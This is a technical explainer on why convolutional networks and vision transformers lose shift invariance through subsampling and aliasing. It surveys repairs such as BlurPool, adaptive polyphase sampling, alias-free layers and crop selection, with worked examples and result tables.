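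| Dense maximum, no subsampling | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 both times |

For this signal, max pooling is less stable than no pooling. It is more stable for a signal with a single 1 among zeros, because max pooling always keeps the 1, while plain subsampling keeps or loses it depending on its position. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes max pooling as a source of stability to shifts in some cases and of sensitivity in others.

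For any signal, averaging pairs gives the same mean output however neighbouring values are paired, because each value counts once. The individual outputs can still change, and the next nonlinearity can turn that into a change in the mean. For example, one pairing might give [0, 1, 0, 1] and the other [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5]. If the next layer subtracts 0.5 and then applies a ReLU, the first becomes [0, 0.5, 0, 0.5] and the second becomes all zeros.

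### Aliasing and the shifts that remain safe

The error in these examples is aliasing, which occurs when a signal contains finer detail than the kept samples can represent. In films, aliasing makes wheels seem to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second. By the sampling theorem, if a network keeps every s-th position, the kept values determine the discarded ones only when every regular pattern in the map takes more than 2s positions to repeat. A finer pattern appears in the kept values as a coarser one that the original map did not contain.

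Zhang's signal shows how this happens. The dense maxima average 0.5 over the odd positions and 1 over the even ones, so they contain an alternating pattern of −0.25 and +0.25 around the overall mean of 0.75. This pattern cancels out over the full row, but subsampling by two keeps only the −0.25s or only the +0.25s, so the mean becomes 0.5 or 1. The original signal has no such alternation, since its odd and even positions both average 0.5. Taking the maximum created this fine detail, and subsampling then turned it into an error in the mean.

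Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, described the problem long before anyone noticed it in neural networks. They studied wavelet transforms, which split a signal into coarse and fine components and subsample each one. When they moved a signal that the transform represents with a single non-zero number by one sample, its energy spread over many numbers in several components. They concluded that shifting the input shifts the output without otherwise changing it only if the shift is a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system.

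In a deep network, the subsampling factors multiply. After one subsampling by two, only shifts by a multiple of two pixels are safe. After a second, only multiples of four are safe, and after a third, only multiples of eight. Zhang confirmed this in a VGG network by comparing feature maps for every cyclic shift of CIFAR-10 images. All layers before the first subsampling were perfectly equivariant, and each subsampling doubled the spacing of the safe shifts. After five, the spacing is 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, so the only safe cyclic shift is one that leaves the image unchanged.

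Azulay and Weiss tested InceptionResNetV2, which takes larger images, and put its total subsampling factor at 60. The network's design therefore guarantees an unchanged label for only one in 60 × 60, or 3,600, combinations of horizontal and vertical shift. Other shifts do not always change the label, because many feature maps vary smoothly enough to keep the error small.

### When global averaging still works

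Azulay and Weiss prove that global averaging remains invariant to shifts after subsampling, as long as the responses that are kept determine those that are discarded.

Write r(x) for the response at position x before subsampling, and xᵢ for the positions that the network keeps. The responses are shiftable, a term Azulay and Weiss take from Simoncelli and colleagues, if interpolation recovers every response from the kept ones:

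r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

B is a fixed bump-shaped function that says how much each kept response contributes to the positions around it. Now add up both sides over all positions x and change the order of the sums:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

K is the sum of the bump's values, which is the same for every kept position because each one uses a shifted copy of the same bump. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map, which a shift doesn't change. The sum over the kept positions is that total divided by K, so a shift doesn't change it either. The average of the kept responses is therefore invariant to shifts, even though the individual responses are not.

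By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable only if it contains no detail too fine for the sampling. A detector might respond with 1 when an eye is exactly at the centre of its patch and with 0 otherwise. If the network keeps every second position, the kept values add up to 1 when the eye falls on a kept position and to 0 when it falls between two. A broader detector might respond with 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at three neighbouring positions. The network then keeps either the 1 or both values of 0.5, so the total is 1 in both cases and the average stays constant. This map is still not fully shiftable, because the kept values do not determine the missing ones exactly. The proof therefore requires more than is needed to keep the average constant.

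The result also covers some distortions other than shifts. If a warp moves one part of the picture left and another part up, the average stays the same as long as each feature, along with the whole patch it depends on, lies inside a part that moves as one piece. A smooth warp meets this condition only approximately.

In practice, however, nonlinearities create new fine detail. Azulay and Weiss blur a single spike into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second one. Depending on the spike's position, this leaves (4, 4) or (1, 6, 1), which both add up to 8. A ReLU that responds only to values above 5 then gives no response to the first and one positive response to the second. So a network that blurs before it subsamples, a repair discussed in the next section, can still lose its invariance one layer later.

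Networks lose shift invariance gradually with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three already trained networks, then shifted the input by one pixel. With early layers, the label changed in fewer than 5% of cases, and the rate rose steadily in deeper layers. In their example feature maps, the last layer of VGG16 gave a broad, blurred response whose total hardly changed when the object moved. The last layers of the two newer networks responded sharply when the object was in one position and not at all when it was in another.

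They also confirmed that subsampling is the cause by training a network without it on CIFAR-10. The network reached about 80% accuracy, the same as a similar network with subsampling, and a one-pixel shift never changed its predicted label. This held even for shrunken pictures in a black frame, which were not in its training data.

### Filters that suit max pooling

*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) proves that max pooling can also reduce aliasing in the first layer of a network. After training on photographs, many first-layer filters look like small patches of parallel stripes, whose width and angle vary from filter to filter. When a texture with matching stripes moves under such a filter, the response is positive when the texture's light stripes line up with the filter's light stripes and negative when they line up with its dark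 ones.

A steadier measure combines two versions of the filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If their responses are a and b, the modulus √(a² + b²) measures the strength of the texture and changes only slowly as the texture moves. Ordinary networks have no such pairs, but a pooling window contains responses from several positions. These responses are at different points in the cycle, so the largest can come close to the modulus.

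If the stripes repeat every four positions and the pooling window covers four, neighbouring responses are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the largest is always between 71% and 100% of full strength. If the stripes repeat every 16 positions, the four responses in the window span less than a quarter of a cycle. They can all be negative, so that a ReLU sets them all to zero, and a few pixels further on they can all be strong.

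Stability thus depends on the width and angle of the stripes and on the spacing of the window. Leterme and colleagues checked this with a fixed set of wavelet filters and found that pooled responses were close to shift-invariant only where they stayed close to the modulus. Their proof covers only the first pooling layer and only filters with a clear stripe pattern. It helps explain why the labels of early-layer classifiers rarely change after a one-pixel shift, but it doesn't cover the deeper layers, where most of the loss occurs.

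### Networks with and without pooling

By 2018 many successful networks had dropped most of their pooling layers and instead shrank their feature maps with strided convolutions, which apply a filter only at every second position. If pooling were the source of stability to small distortions, these networks should have been much less stable. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*.

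The researchers warped each ImageNet picture by laying a 5 by 5 grid of control points over it, moving each point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and filling in a smooth displacement field between the points. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they used a 3 by 3 grid and moved the points by up to 2 pixels. The warped pictures still looked like the same objects to a person.

For each layer, they compared the response r(x) to a picture x with the response r(τx) to its warped copy:

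sensitivity = d(r(x), r(τx)) / median of d(r(x), r(y))

Here d is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers), and y stands for other pictures. A sensitivity of 0 means the warp changed nothing in that layer, and 1 means the warped copy differed from the original as much as an unrelated picture typically does. They averaged the result over 128 images and trained every network five times from different random starting weights.

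Ruderman and colleagues compared versions of VGG that differed only in how they halved their feature maps. On ImageNet, they compared max pooling with strided convolution. On CIFAR-10, they also tried average pooling, a strided convolution without a nonlinearity, and keeping only the top left value of each 2-by-2 block.

Before training, the networks with pooling were clearly more stable to warps than those without, as the traditional view predicts. After training, the two had nearly the same sensitivity at each layer, and on CIFAR-10 even the crudest form of subsampling ended up close to the rest. The networks with max pooling had become more sensitive to warps during training. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling initially makes a network too stable for the task, and that training has to remove some of that stability.

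They traced the remaining stability to the smoothness of the filters. A filter is smooth if its neighbouring weights are similar, so a pattern shifted by one pixel is multiplied by nearly the same weights. Applying the filter [1, 2, 1], for instance, is the same as summing neighbouring pairs twice, so it already does something like average pooling. To measure roughness, they added up the differences between neighbouring weights and divided by the total size of the weights. A filter with nine equal weights scores 0, and the random filters at the start of training scored about 1.87.

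Three experiments connect smooth filters with stability:

- Blurring the random starting filters made untrained networks less sensitive to warps, and stronger blurring had a larger effect.
- Networks learned smoother filters when the task demanded more stability. In this test, each class consisted of warped copies of a single handwritten digit, and Ruderman and colleagues varied the strength of the warps.
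- On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, filters became smoother during training in every type of network, with or without pooling.

The agreement between networks also depends on the labels being related to the images. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, networks with different kinds of subsampling developed quite different patterns of sensitivity.

These results show that a network can become as stable as ordinary image classification requires without pooling between its layers, and that such pooling does not determine how stable the network will be. They do not show that subsampling is safe. Every network in the comparison halved its maps four or five times, so all of them were open to aliasing, and two networks can be equally stable on average while both change their labels after a one-pixel shift. The results also do not show that global pooling is unnecessary,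 because every network ended with global averaging. Ruderman and colleagues also point out that they measured only average sensitivity to random warps. Engstrom and colleagues found a large gap between random and worst-case distortions, so networks with the same average could still differ in the worst case.

Later work qualifies the claim that training makes networks less stable. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) measures how strongly a network reacts to smooth warps compared with random changes to the image. By this measure, modern networks have no special stability before training and acquire it by learning from about 1,000 or more examples. The two findings are compatible because a network can become more sensitive to warps, relative to the differences between pictures, while its sensitivity to random changes grows even faster.

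A follow-up, *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022), finds that networks learn two kinds of pooling. In spatial pooling, a filter combines neighbouring positions, as the smooth filters above do. In channel pooling, a layer combines the responses of different feature maps. For example, two maps might respond to slightly different versions of the same edge, so their sum changes less than either map alone when the edge is distorted. Comparing networks only by their built-in pooling layers leaves out both kinds.

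### Too much freedom

A pooling layer can also absorb differences that the classifier needs. Max pooling chooses the largest response in each window separately, so it can select a value on the left in one window and on the right in the next. Real warps are smoother, because when one part of a pen stroke moves right, the neighbouring parts usually do too. Otsuzuki, Hayashi and colleagues argue in *Regularized Pooling* (2020) that this extra freedom can erase the features that distinguish similar classes. In their feature maps, max pooling with 5-by-5 windows filled in the holes of an 8, and the network classified the digit as a 5.

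Their remedy limits where each window can take its value from. For every window, they record the direction Δ from its centre to the largest response. Then they replace it with the average direction over a block of w by w neighbouring windows:

Δ̃ = (1/w²) Σ Δ

The window returns the value at this averaged position, rounded to a whole pixel. Suppose w is 3, and the largest response lies one pixel left of centre in one window but one pixel right of centre in its eight neighbours. The average horizontal direction is (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.8, which rounds to 1. The middle window therefore returns the value one pixel right of its centre, even though the value on the left is larger. Unlike average pooling, the method smooths only the choice of position, not the values.

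Otsuzuki and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and letters enlarged to 60 by 60 pixels, replacing only the first pooling layer. The network learned faster than with max or average pooling and confused fewer 7s with 9s and fewer a's with e's. For pairs with clearer differences, such as 2 and 7 or C and O, the three methods did about equally well. We would expect this pattern if ordinary max pooling had been erasing small but important details.

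The advantage was larger with 5-by-5 windows than with 3-by-3 windows, and many networks use only 2-by-2 windows, which have much less freedom. The method also does not eliminate sensitivity to shifts. In the main test it kept one value from each 5-by-5 block, so a one-pixel shift still changes which responses fall into which block.

### Global averaging in VGG-16

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured how much VGG-16 gains from global averaging. They kept its trained filters, replaced only the classifier at the end, and compared four versions:

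- **Base** gives the final layer every position of every feature map.
- **Final** gives it only the global average of each of the last feature maps.
- **Multi** gives it the global averages after every pooling layer in the network.
- **Flat** gives it the same averages as Multi and also every position of the last maps.

They tested each version on the cyclic shifts of up to 50 pixels described earlier. The loss in the table is accuracy on unshifted pictures minus accuracy on shifted ones.

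| Version | Trained weights | Mean accuracy over all shifts (%) | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5,243,040 | 64 | 0.09 |
| Multi | 235,680 | 63.6 | 0.05 |
| Final | 82,080 | 66.4 | 0.06 |
| Flat | 5,478,560 | 67 | 0.09 |

Global averaging cut the loss by a third in Final and by nearly half in Multi. Flat, a control, has all of Multi's averages but also the position-by-position weights of Base, and its loss is as large as Base's. Adding position-free information was therefore not enough, and the gain came from removing the weights that depend on position.

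The study's summary reports an accuracy of 66.4% on ImageNet together with a fall in the loss from 0.09 to 0.05, but these figures come from different versions. Final had an accuracy of 66.4% and a loss of 0.06, while Multi had an accuracy of 63.6% and a loss of 0.05. The 66.4% is also not comparable with the usual ImageNet scores, because Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used only 160 of the 1,000 classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, which is an easier task. The weight counts are consistent with 160 classes, since 512 averages for each class, plus one constant per class, make 82,080.

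The accuracies are also means over all the shifts. Adding the loss back gives roughly 73% for Base on unshifted pictures, 72% for Final and 69% for Multi. Final is therefore more stable than Base and almost as accurate on unshifted pictures, while Multi has a slightly smaller loss but is about four points less accurate on them. The saving in size is real but smaller than the summary suggests. The reduction of about 90% is relative to the standard VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. The Base version in the experiment had 20 million, and Final removed about a quarter of those.

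To find the source of the remaining sensitivity, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues trained a simple network with one pooling layer and a global average on handwritten digits, then shifted the digits pixel by pixel. With pooling windows of two, accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels and dipped in between. With windows of three and four, it peaked at multiples of three and four, respectively. The VGG-16 network with Multi's averages showed similar regular bands on digit images of 128 and 256 pixels. At 128 pixels, it lost at most about 0.04 in accuracy, while Base lost nearly all its accuracy at some shifts.

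The regular peaks on digits match what we would expect from subsampling, but subsampling does not explain the whole loss on photographs. The cyclic shifts also moved a seam into the photographs and could split an object in two, which can lower accuracy even in a network with no aliasing. Global averaging did not help with rotation, as Alabau-Bosque and colleagues expected. The accuracy of all four versions fell steadily as the rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees, because rotating a picture changes the responses themselves as well as their positions.

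## Keeping the answer steady when the image shifts

Subsampling breaks shift invariance in convolutional networks, so the simplest fix is to remove it. Azulay and Weiss's small network without subsampling never changed its label after a one-pixel shift, but the same design needs far more computation for larger pictures. A typical network for 224 by 224 pixel pictures halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, which leaves 7 by 7 (49) positions. Without the halving, the last maps would have 50,176 positions, or 1,024 times as many.

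The filters would also need to cover a wider area. After subsampling by two, a filter with weights [1, 2, 1] covers five positions of the original map. To cover the same five without subsampling, the network has to spread the weights out as [1, 0, 2, 0, 1]. Azulay and Weiss show that a network with spread-out filters produces every value that the ordinary network does, plus all the values in between. Which of these values the ordinary network keeps depends on where the picture lies on the grid. The other repairs keep the subsampling and try to make the answer depend less on the picture's position.

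### Blurring before subsampling

In the last section, max pooling turned the signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] into [0, 1, 0, 1], but gave [1, 1, 1, 1] after a one-step shift. Both outputs are samples of the dense maximum, [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1]. Zhang's repair, BlurPool, blurs the dense maximum before subsampling it. With the filter [1, 2, 1]/4, each new value is half the old value plus a quarter of each neighbour:

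[0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75]

Keeping every second value now gives [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] before the shift and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75] after it. The outputs still differ, but both have a mean of 0.75, which is also the mean of the dense maximum. The filter works because it cancels any pattern that alternates in sign from one position to the next. For a pattern of +1 and −1, half of +1 plus a quarter of −1 from each neighbor is zero.

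The same fix works for strided convolutions. The network applies the filter and the ReLU at every position, then blurs and subsamples. Average pooling is already a weak blur with two equal weights, so Zhang replaces it with a stronger blur. On ImageNet, he tried filters with two, three and five weights, and the longest was [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16.

These filters raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on unshifted pictures also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring discards information. Zhang suggests that the blur acts as regularisation, discouraging the network from relying on accidental details of the training pictures. One source of aliasing remained because he did not blur at ResNet-50's first strided convolution. Running that layer at full resolution would have needed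 too much computation.

BlurPool helps less when the training pictures include shifted copies. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted copies had a consistency of 88.1%, and a blur with seven weights raised it to 98.1%. With shifted copies in training, the same blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on randomly shifted pictures fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

### Why blurring is not enough

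Azulay and Weiss used their one-pixel shifts to test ImageNet networks that include blurring. When photographs were shrunk and placed in a black frame, the shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, it changed the label for up to 20% of the least typical pictures.

Their spike example from the last section shows why. The blurred and subsampled spike was either (4, 4) or (1, 6, 1), with a sum of 8 both times. Subtracting 5 and applying a ReLU turns these into (0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the sums become 0 and 1. (The table in the paper gives 6 for the second sum, which is the value before the subtraction.)

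BlurPool's outputs for the running signal have the same weakness. Subtracting 0.75 and applying a ReLU turns [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] into [0, 0.25, 0, 0.25], but turns the four values of 0.75 into zeros. A stronger blur doesn't solve this. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that even an ideal blur, which removes exactly the detail too fine for the new grid, leaves two different sets of samples, which a threshold can treat differently. The size of the effect depends on the weights and constants the network learned, so blurring alone cannot guarantee a stable label.

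### Choosing samples by their content

Chaman and Dokmanić propose another method, adaptive polyphase sampling. An ordinary network that subsamples by two always keeps the same positions, such as the odd ones. Their method keeps either the odd or the even positions, whichever set of values has the larger norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values).

In the running signal, the odd and even positions both hold [0, 1, 0, 1], so the method has no basis for choosing between them. In its dense maximum, the odd positions hold [0, 1, 0, 1], with a norm of 1.41, and the even positions hold [1, 1, 1, 1], with a norm of 2. The method keeps the even positions. A one-step shift to the left turns the dense maximum into [1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0]. The four ones are now at the odd positions, so the method keeps those and again outputs [1, 1, 1, 1].

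The argument holds for any cyclic shift by whole pixels, provided that the stride divides the width and height of the map:

1. The shift moves each set of samples to other positions and may rotate its order, but does not change its values.
2. The norm does not depend on order, so the same set wins.
3. The next layers therefore receive the same values, at most shifted, and any ReLU treats them alike.
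4. The same reasoning applies at each later subsampling, and global averaging removes any shift that is left.

In two dimensions, subsampling by two gives four sets to choose from, and all the feature maps in a layer use the same choice. Exact ties between sets can break the guarantee. On the 50,000 ImageNet test images, ties affected 2 images when the network also used a three-weight blur and 10 when it used a five-weight blur.

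The method makes aliasing repeatable but does not remove it. In the example, it always returns a mean of 1, although the mean of the dense maximum is 0.75. Chaman and Dokmanić therefore also combined it with blurring. They trained versions of ResNet-18 without any shifted pictures and tested them with cyclic shifts:

| ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet consistency | ImageNet accuracy |
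|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subsampling | 90.9 | 92.0 | 80.4 | 64.9 |
| Blur with five weights | 98.2 | 94.3 | 87.9 | 66.9 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100 | 94.0 | 100 | 67.1 |
| Both | 100 | 94.5 | 99.98 | 67.5 |

Accuracy rose partly because the networks had not been trained on shifted images. When Michaeli and colleagues added polyphase sampling to ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and trained it the usual way, accuracy stayed at 82.1%.

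The guarantee is most useful on unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% for the blurred network, and from 97.8% to 84.9% for an ordinary network trained on shifted copies. The polyphase networks stayed at 100%. But every network classified fewer than half of the upside-down pictures correctly, so many of the stable answers were wrong.

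Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) propose Gaussian-Hermite sampling in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*. It reaches the same guarantee by moving the map into a standard position. Each layer finds the largest value in its feature map, centres a fixed family of smooth wave patterns there, measures how strongly each pattern is present, and rebuilds a smaller map from those measurements. After a cyclic shift, the largest value and the patterns move together, so the smaller map stays the same. As with polyphase sampling, the proof covers only whole-pixel shifts and requires that there be no tie for the largest value.

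Singh and colleagues report that their method gives ResNet-18 100% consistency and 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5% accuracy for polyphase sampling with a blur. On ResNet-20, both methods reached about 91.7%. The accuracies for the rival methods match those in Chaman and Dokmanić's paper to the second decimal, so they were probably taken from that paper, and differences in training could explain a one-point lead. In a speed test on small images, both methods took about ten times as long as max pooling, while BlurPool took about one and a half times as long.

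### Shifts of half a pixel

The guarantees above do not cover the fractional shifts that cameras usually produce. To shift the running signal by half a pixel, draw a smooth curve through its values, with no detail too fine for the grid, and read the curve halfway between the old positions. This gives

[−0.21, 0.5, 1.21, 0.5, −0.21, 0.5, 1.21, 0.5]

The curve passes below 0 and above 1 because it has to run smoothly through pairs of zeros and pairs of ones. The mean of the signal is still 0.5. But its dense maximum is now [0.5, 1.21, 1.21, 0.5, 0.5, 1.21, 1.21, 0.5], with a mean of 0.85 instead of 0.75. The maximum has introduced an error before any subsampling, and neither repair removes it:

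| Mean output | Original | One-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| BlurPool | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |

Polyphase sampling fails here because a half-pixel shift creates new values. Neither set of samples from the shifted signal is [1, 1, 1, 1], so choosing between them cannot restore the earlier output. A network without subsampling has the same problem.

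The failure also occurs in full-size networks. Michaeli and colleagues found that ConvNeXt with polyphase sampling kept the same label after practically every whole-pixel cyclic shift, but after only 93.2% of half-pixel shifts, compared with 92.0% for the ordinary ConvNeXt.

### Removing aliasing from every layer

Michaeli and colleagues built a version of ConvNeXt whose subsampling and nonlinearities cause no aliasing. They treat each feature map as samples of a smooth surface and require every layer to act as it would on the surface itself.

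The nonlinearity is the hard part. A ReLU puts a sharp corner into a smooth curve, and a corner contains arbitrarily fine detail, so no finite grid can represent it exactly. GELU, the smoother function that ConvNeXt normally uses, also creates arbitrarily fine detail. A polynomial of degree d, however, makes detail at most d times finer, so a fine enough grid can represent it. For example, squaring a wave that repeats every eight positions produces a constant plus a wave that repeats every four.

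The alias-free layer therefore works in four steps:

1. Interpolate the map onto a grid twice as fine.
2. Apply a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² to each value. Training sets the three coefficients separately for each feature map.
3. Remove all detail too fine for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

In the running signal, a polynomial as simple as squaring keeps the mean steady under a half-pixel shift. The squares of the original values have a mean of 0.5, and so do the squares of the shifted values, since 0.04, 0.25, 1.46 and 0.25 add up to 2 over four positions. Higher powers don't always give this stability without the finer grid. After ideal blurring and subsampling, the sum of the squares is the same whichever set of samples the network keeps. Chaman and Dokmanić state that this is true of any power, but it fails for cubes. The wave 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 is smooth enough to subsample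 by two, which leaves either (1, −0.5, −0.5) or (0.5, −1, 0.5). The squares of both sets add up to 1.5, but the cubes add up to 0.75 for the first and −0.75 for the second.

Michaeli and colleagues had to change two other parts of ConvNeXt. Its normalisation step divides the values at each position by their own spread. This is another nonlinearity, so they divided the whole layer by one number instead. ConvNeXt also begins by subsampling by a factor of four, with no nonlinearity beforehand. Blurring there has the same effect as lowering the resolution of the photograph, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.0%. Adding a nonlinearity before the blur raised accuracy to 81.5%.

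The table gives ordinary accuracy and worst-case accuracy under three sets of cyclic shifts. The whole-pixel and half-pixel sets contain shifts of up to about 31 pixels in each direction, and the fine set contains shifts by fractions of a pixel with denominators up to 12.

| ConvNeXt version (%) | Unshifted | Worst whole-pixel | Worst half-pixel | Worst fine fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 |
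| Polyphase sampling | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 76.3 |
| Alias-free | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

The half-pixel column overstates how well polyphase sampling works. The network must give the same answer for shifts that differ by a whole pixel, such as 0.5 and 1.5 pixels, so the 3,969 shifts in that set can produce only four different outputs. The fine fractions test many more outputs, and on them polyphase sampling does slightly worse than no repair.

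The alias-free network loses 1.1 points of ordinary accuracy, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalisation. But its accuracy doesn't depend on the shift, even when the picture quality is poor. On the most degraded ImageNet-C photographs, fractional shifts reduced the other networks' remaining accuracy by up to 23%. The larger drawback of the alias-free network is computing time, since training took 418 hours instead of 84 and classifying a picture took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. Michaeli and colleagues expect better-optimised code to remove much of this difference.

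Researchers have also applied these ideas to networks whose output is another image. *UNet-AF* (2026) describes how to make U-Nets, a common design for such tasks, equivariant to shifts smaller than a pixel.

### A vision transformer without aliasing

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a list of numbers. This subsamples the image by 16 in a single step, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry replace this step with a short series of convolutions that blur and subsample gradually.

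The patches then exchange information through attention. Each patch i has a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are lists of numbers computed from the patch. Leaving out a scaling factor, ordinary attention gives patch i the output

Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

A shift by exactly one patch leaves each sum unchanged, because it only reorders the terms. After a smaller shift, the keys are sampled at different points on the same smooth surface. The scores qᵢ·kⱼ vary smoothly from patch to patch, but the exponential adds finer detail, as a ReLU does, so the sums over patches depend on where the samples fall.

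Michaeli and Soudry use cross-covariance attention, an existing alternative from the XCiT transformer, which compares channels instead of patches. A channel is one entry in the patches' lists, followed across the whole picture, so it plays the part of a feature map. With Q, K and V for the tables of queries, keys and values, one row per patch, the output is

V softmax(KᵀQ/τ)

Here τ is a scale that the network learns, and softmax turns scores into weights as in the formula above. XCiT first scales each channel of Q and K to length one, which does not affect the argument.

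Each entry of KᵀQ is the sum over positions of one key channel times one query channel. A shift moves both channels by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. This also holds for shifts by a fraction of a position, because each channel is a sum of waves, the shift delays matching waves equally, and the delays cancel in the product. The mean of the squared running signal stayed at 0.5 for the same reason. Since KᵀQ doesn't change, its softmax doesn't either. The layer mixes the channels of V with the same weights at every position, so its output shifts with V.

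| XCiT-Small (%) | Accuracy | Half-pixel consistency | Worst whole-pixel | Worst half-pixel | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 |

The whole-pixel test allowed shifts of up to six pixels and the half-pixel test only up to three, so the two worst-case columns are not comparable. In each column, the alias-free version scores about ten points higher than the ordinary one, and its ordinary accuracy is only 0.2 points lower. It took seven times as long to train, mainly because of the conversions between grids.

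Consistency is just short of 100% because Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU. Applying it on a finer grid removes most of its aliasing, but not all. Polynomial activations, which worked in ConvNeXt, would have made the guarantee exact, but they lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8% in the smaller XCiT-Nano.

Results are mixed on whether built-in invariance helps most when training pictures are scarce, even though it leaves the network less to learn. After training on ImageNet and then on a smaller collection, the alias-free XCiT-Small was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs. When trained on those collections alone, it was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate.

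### Padding and other clues to position

Even without aliasing, a network's output can depend on how far an object is from the edge of the image. A filter that covers three positions needs a neighbour on each side, so most networks surround each feature map with zeros. If a filter adds three neighbouring values in a row of ones with zeros outside it, the output is [2, 3, 3, …, 3, 2]. If the next layer subtracts each value from 3, it gets [1, 0, 0, …, 0, 1], which marks the two edges. Each further filter can carry the mark one position inwards, and after subsampling by two, each step covers two of the old positions. Deep layers can therefore respond to an object's distance from the edge.

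The networks in the cyclic tests avoid edge effects by wrapping their filters around the edges. Chaman and Dokmanić also tested ResNet-18 with ordinary zero padding and with shifts made by moving a crop. On CIFAR-10, the consistency of the network with polyphase sampling fell from 100% to 95.1%, while the ordinary network scored 90.8%. A wide enough border of zeros around the picture would keep the edge effects away from the object, but it would also make every feature map larger.

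Many transformers encode position directly by adding a learned list of numbers to each patch according to its place in the picture, so the same patch gives different values in different places. Some designs encode only the distance between two patches, which removes the dependence on absolute position, but a one-pixel shift still changes what each patch contains. When Michaeli and Soudry removed the position codes from XCiT-Nano, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%. XCiT's convolutions between attention layers already provide information about which patches are neighbours, so a transformer without such convolutions might lose accuracy.

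### When new scenery enters the picture

None of these guarantees covers realistic shifts, except where a realistic shift is the same as a cyclic one. Michaeli and colleagues mention objects on a uniform background, such as scans of the retina, and sideways turns of a 360-degree camera. No network could have a complete guarantee for realistic shifts, since a large enough shift moves the object out of the image.

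Alias-free networks still do better than ordinary ones on realistic shifts. Michaeli and colleagues moved a crop by up to ten pixels in each direction and measured worst-case accuracy. The alias-free ConvNeXt beat the ordinary version by 2.9 points and polyphase sampling by 2 points. The original ConvNeXt, which pads with zeros, did worst. Michaeli and Soudry's realistic tests included three other kinds of transformer, and the alias-free transformer again had the highest worst-case accuracy.

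Shifman and Weiss used a stricter test. They searched 1,300 pictures of the same class for the one most similar to the original, comparing the numbers that a network computes just before its final classification. Then they shifted the original by one pixel and searched again. For the alias-free ConvNeXt, at least one realistic one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture in about 10% of cases, although the label changed in only 2.7%. For an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size, the figures were 41% and 10%. Removing aliasing therefore prevents most of the changes, even where its guarantee does not apply.

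### Selecting a crop

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy is to standardise the picture before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. Their program gives every possible crop of a fixed size a score that depends only on the pixels inside it. It keeps only the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, then passes the highest-scoring of these to the classifier. The program only needs to choose the same crop after the picture moves, even if that crop is poorly centred on the object.

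The running signal, [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1], shows when this works. We can score each four-value crop by multiplying its values by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the products, ignoring the rule about neighbours. The best crop is [0, 0, 1, 1], with a score of 7. When the window moves one step to the right, the first 0 leaves and a new value enters at the end. If the new value is 0, the best crop is still [0, 0, 1, 1]. If it is 1, the new crop [0, 1, 1, 1] scores 9 and is chosen instead. Cyclic shifts bring in no new values, so a version that also scores wrapped-around crops is guaranteed to give exactly the same answer after any cyclic shift by whole pixels.

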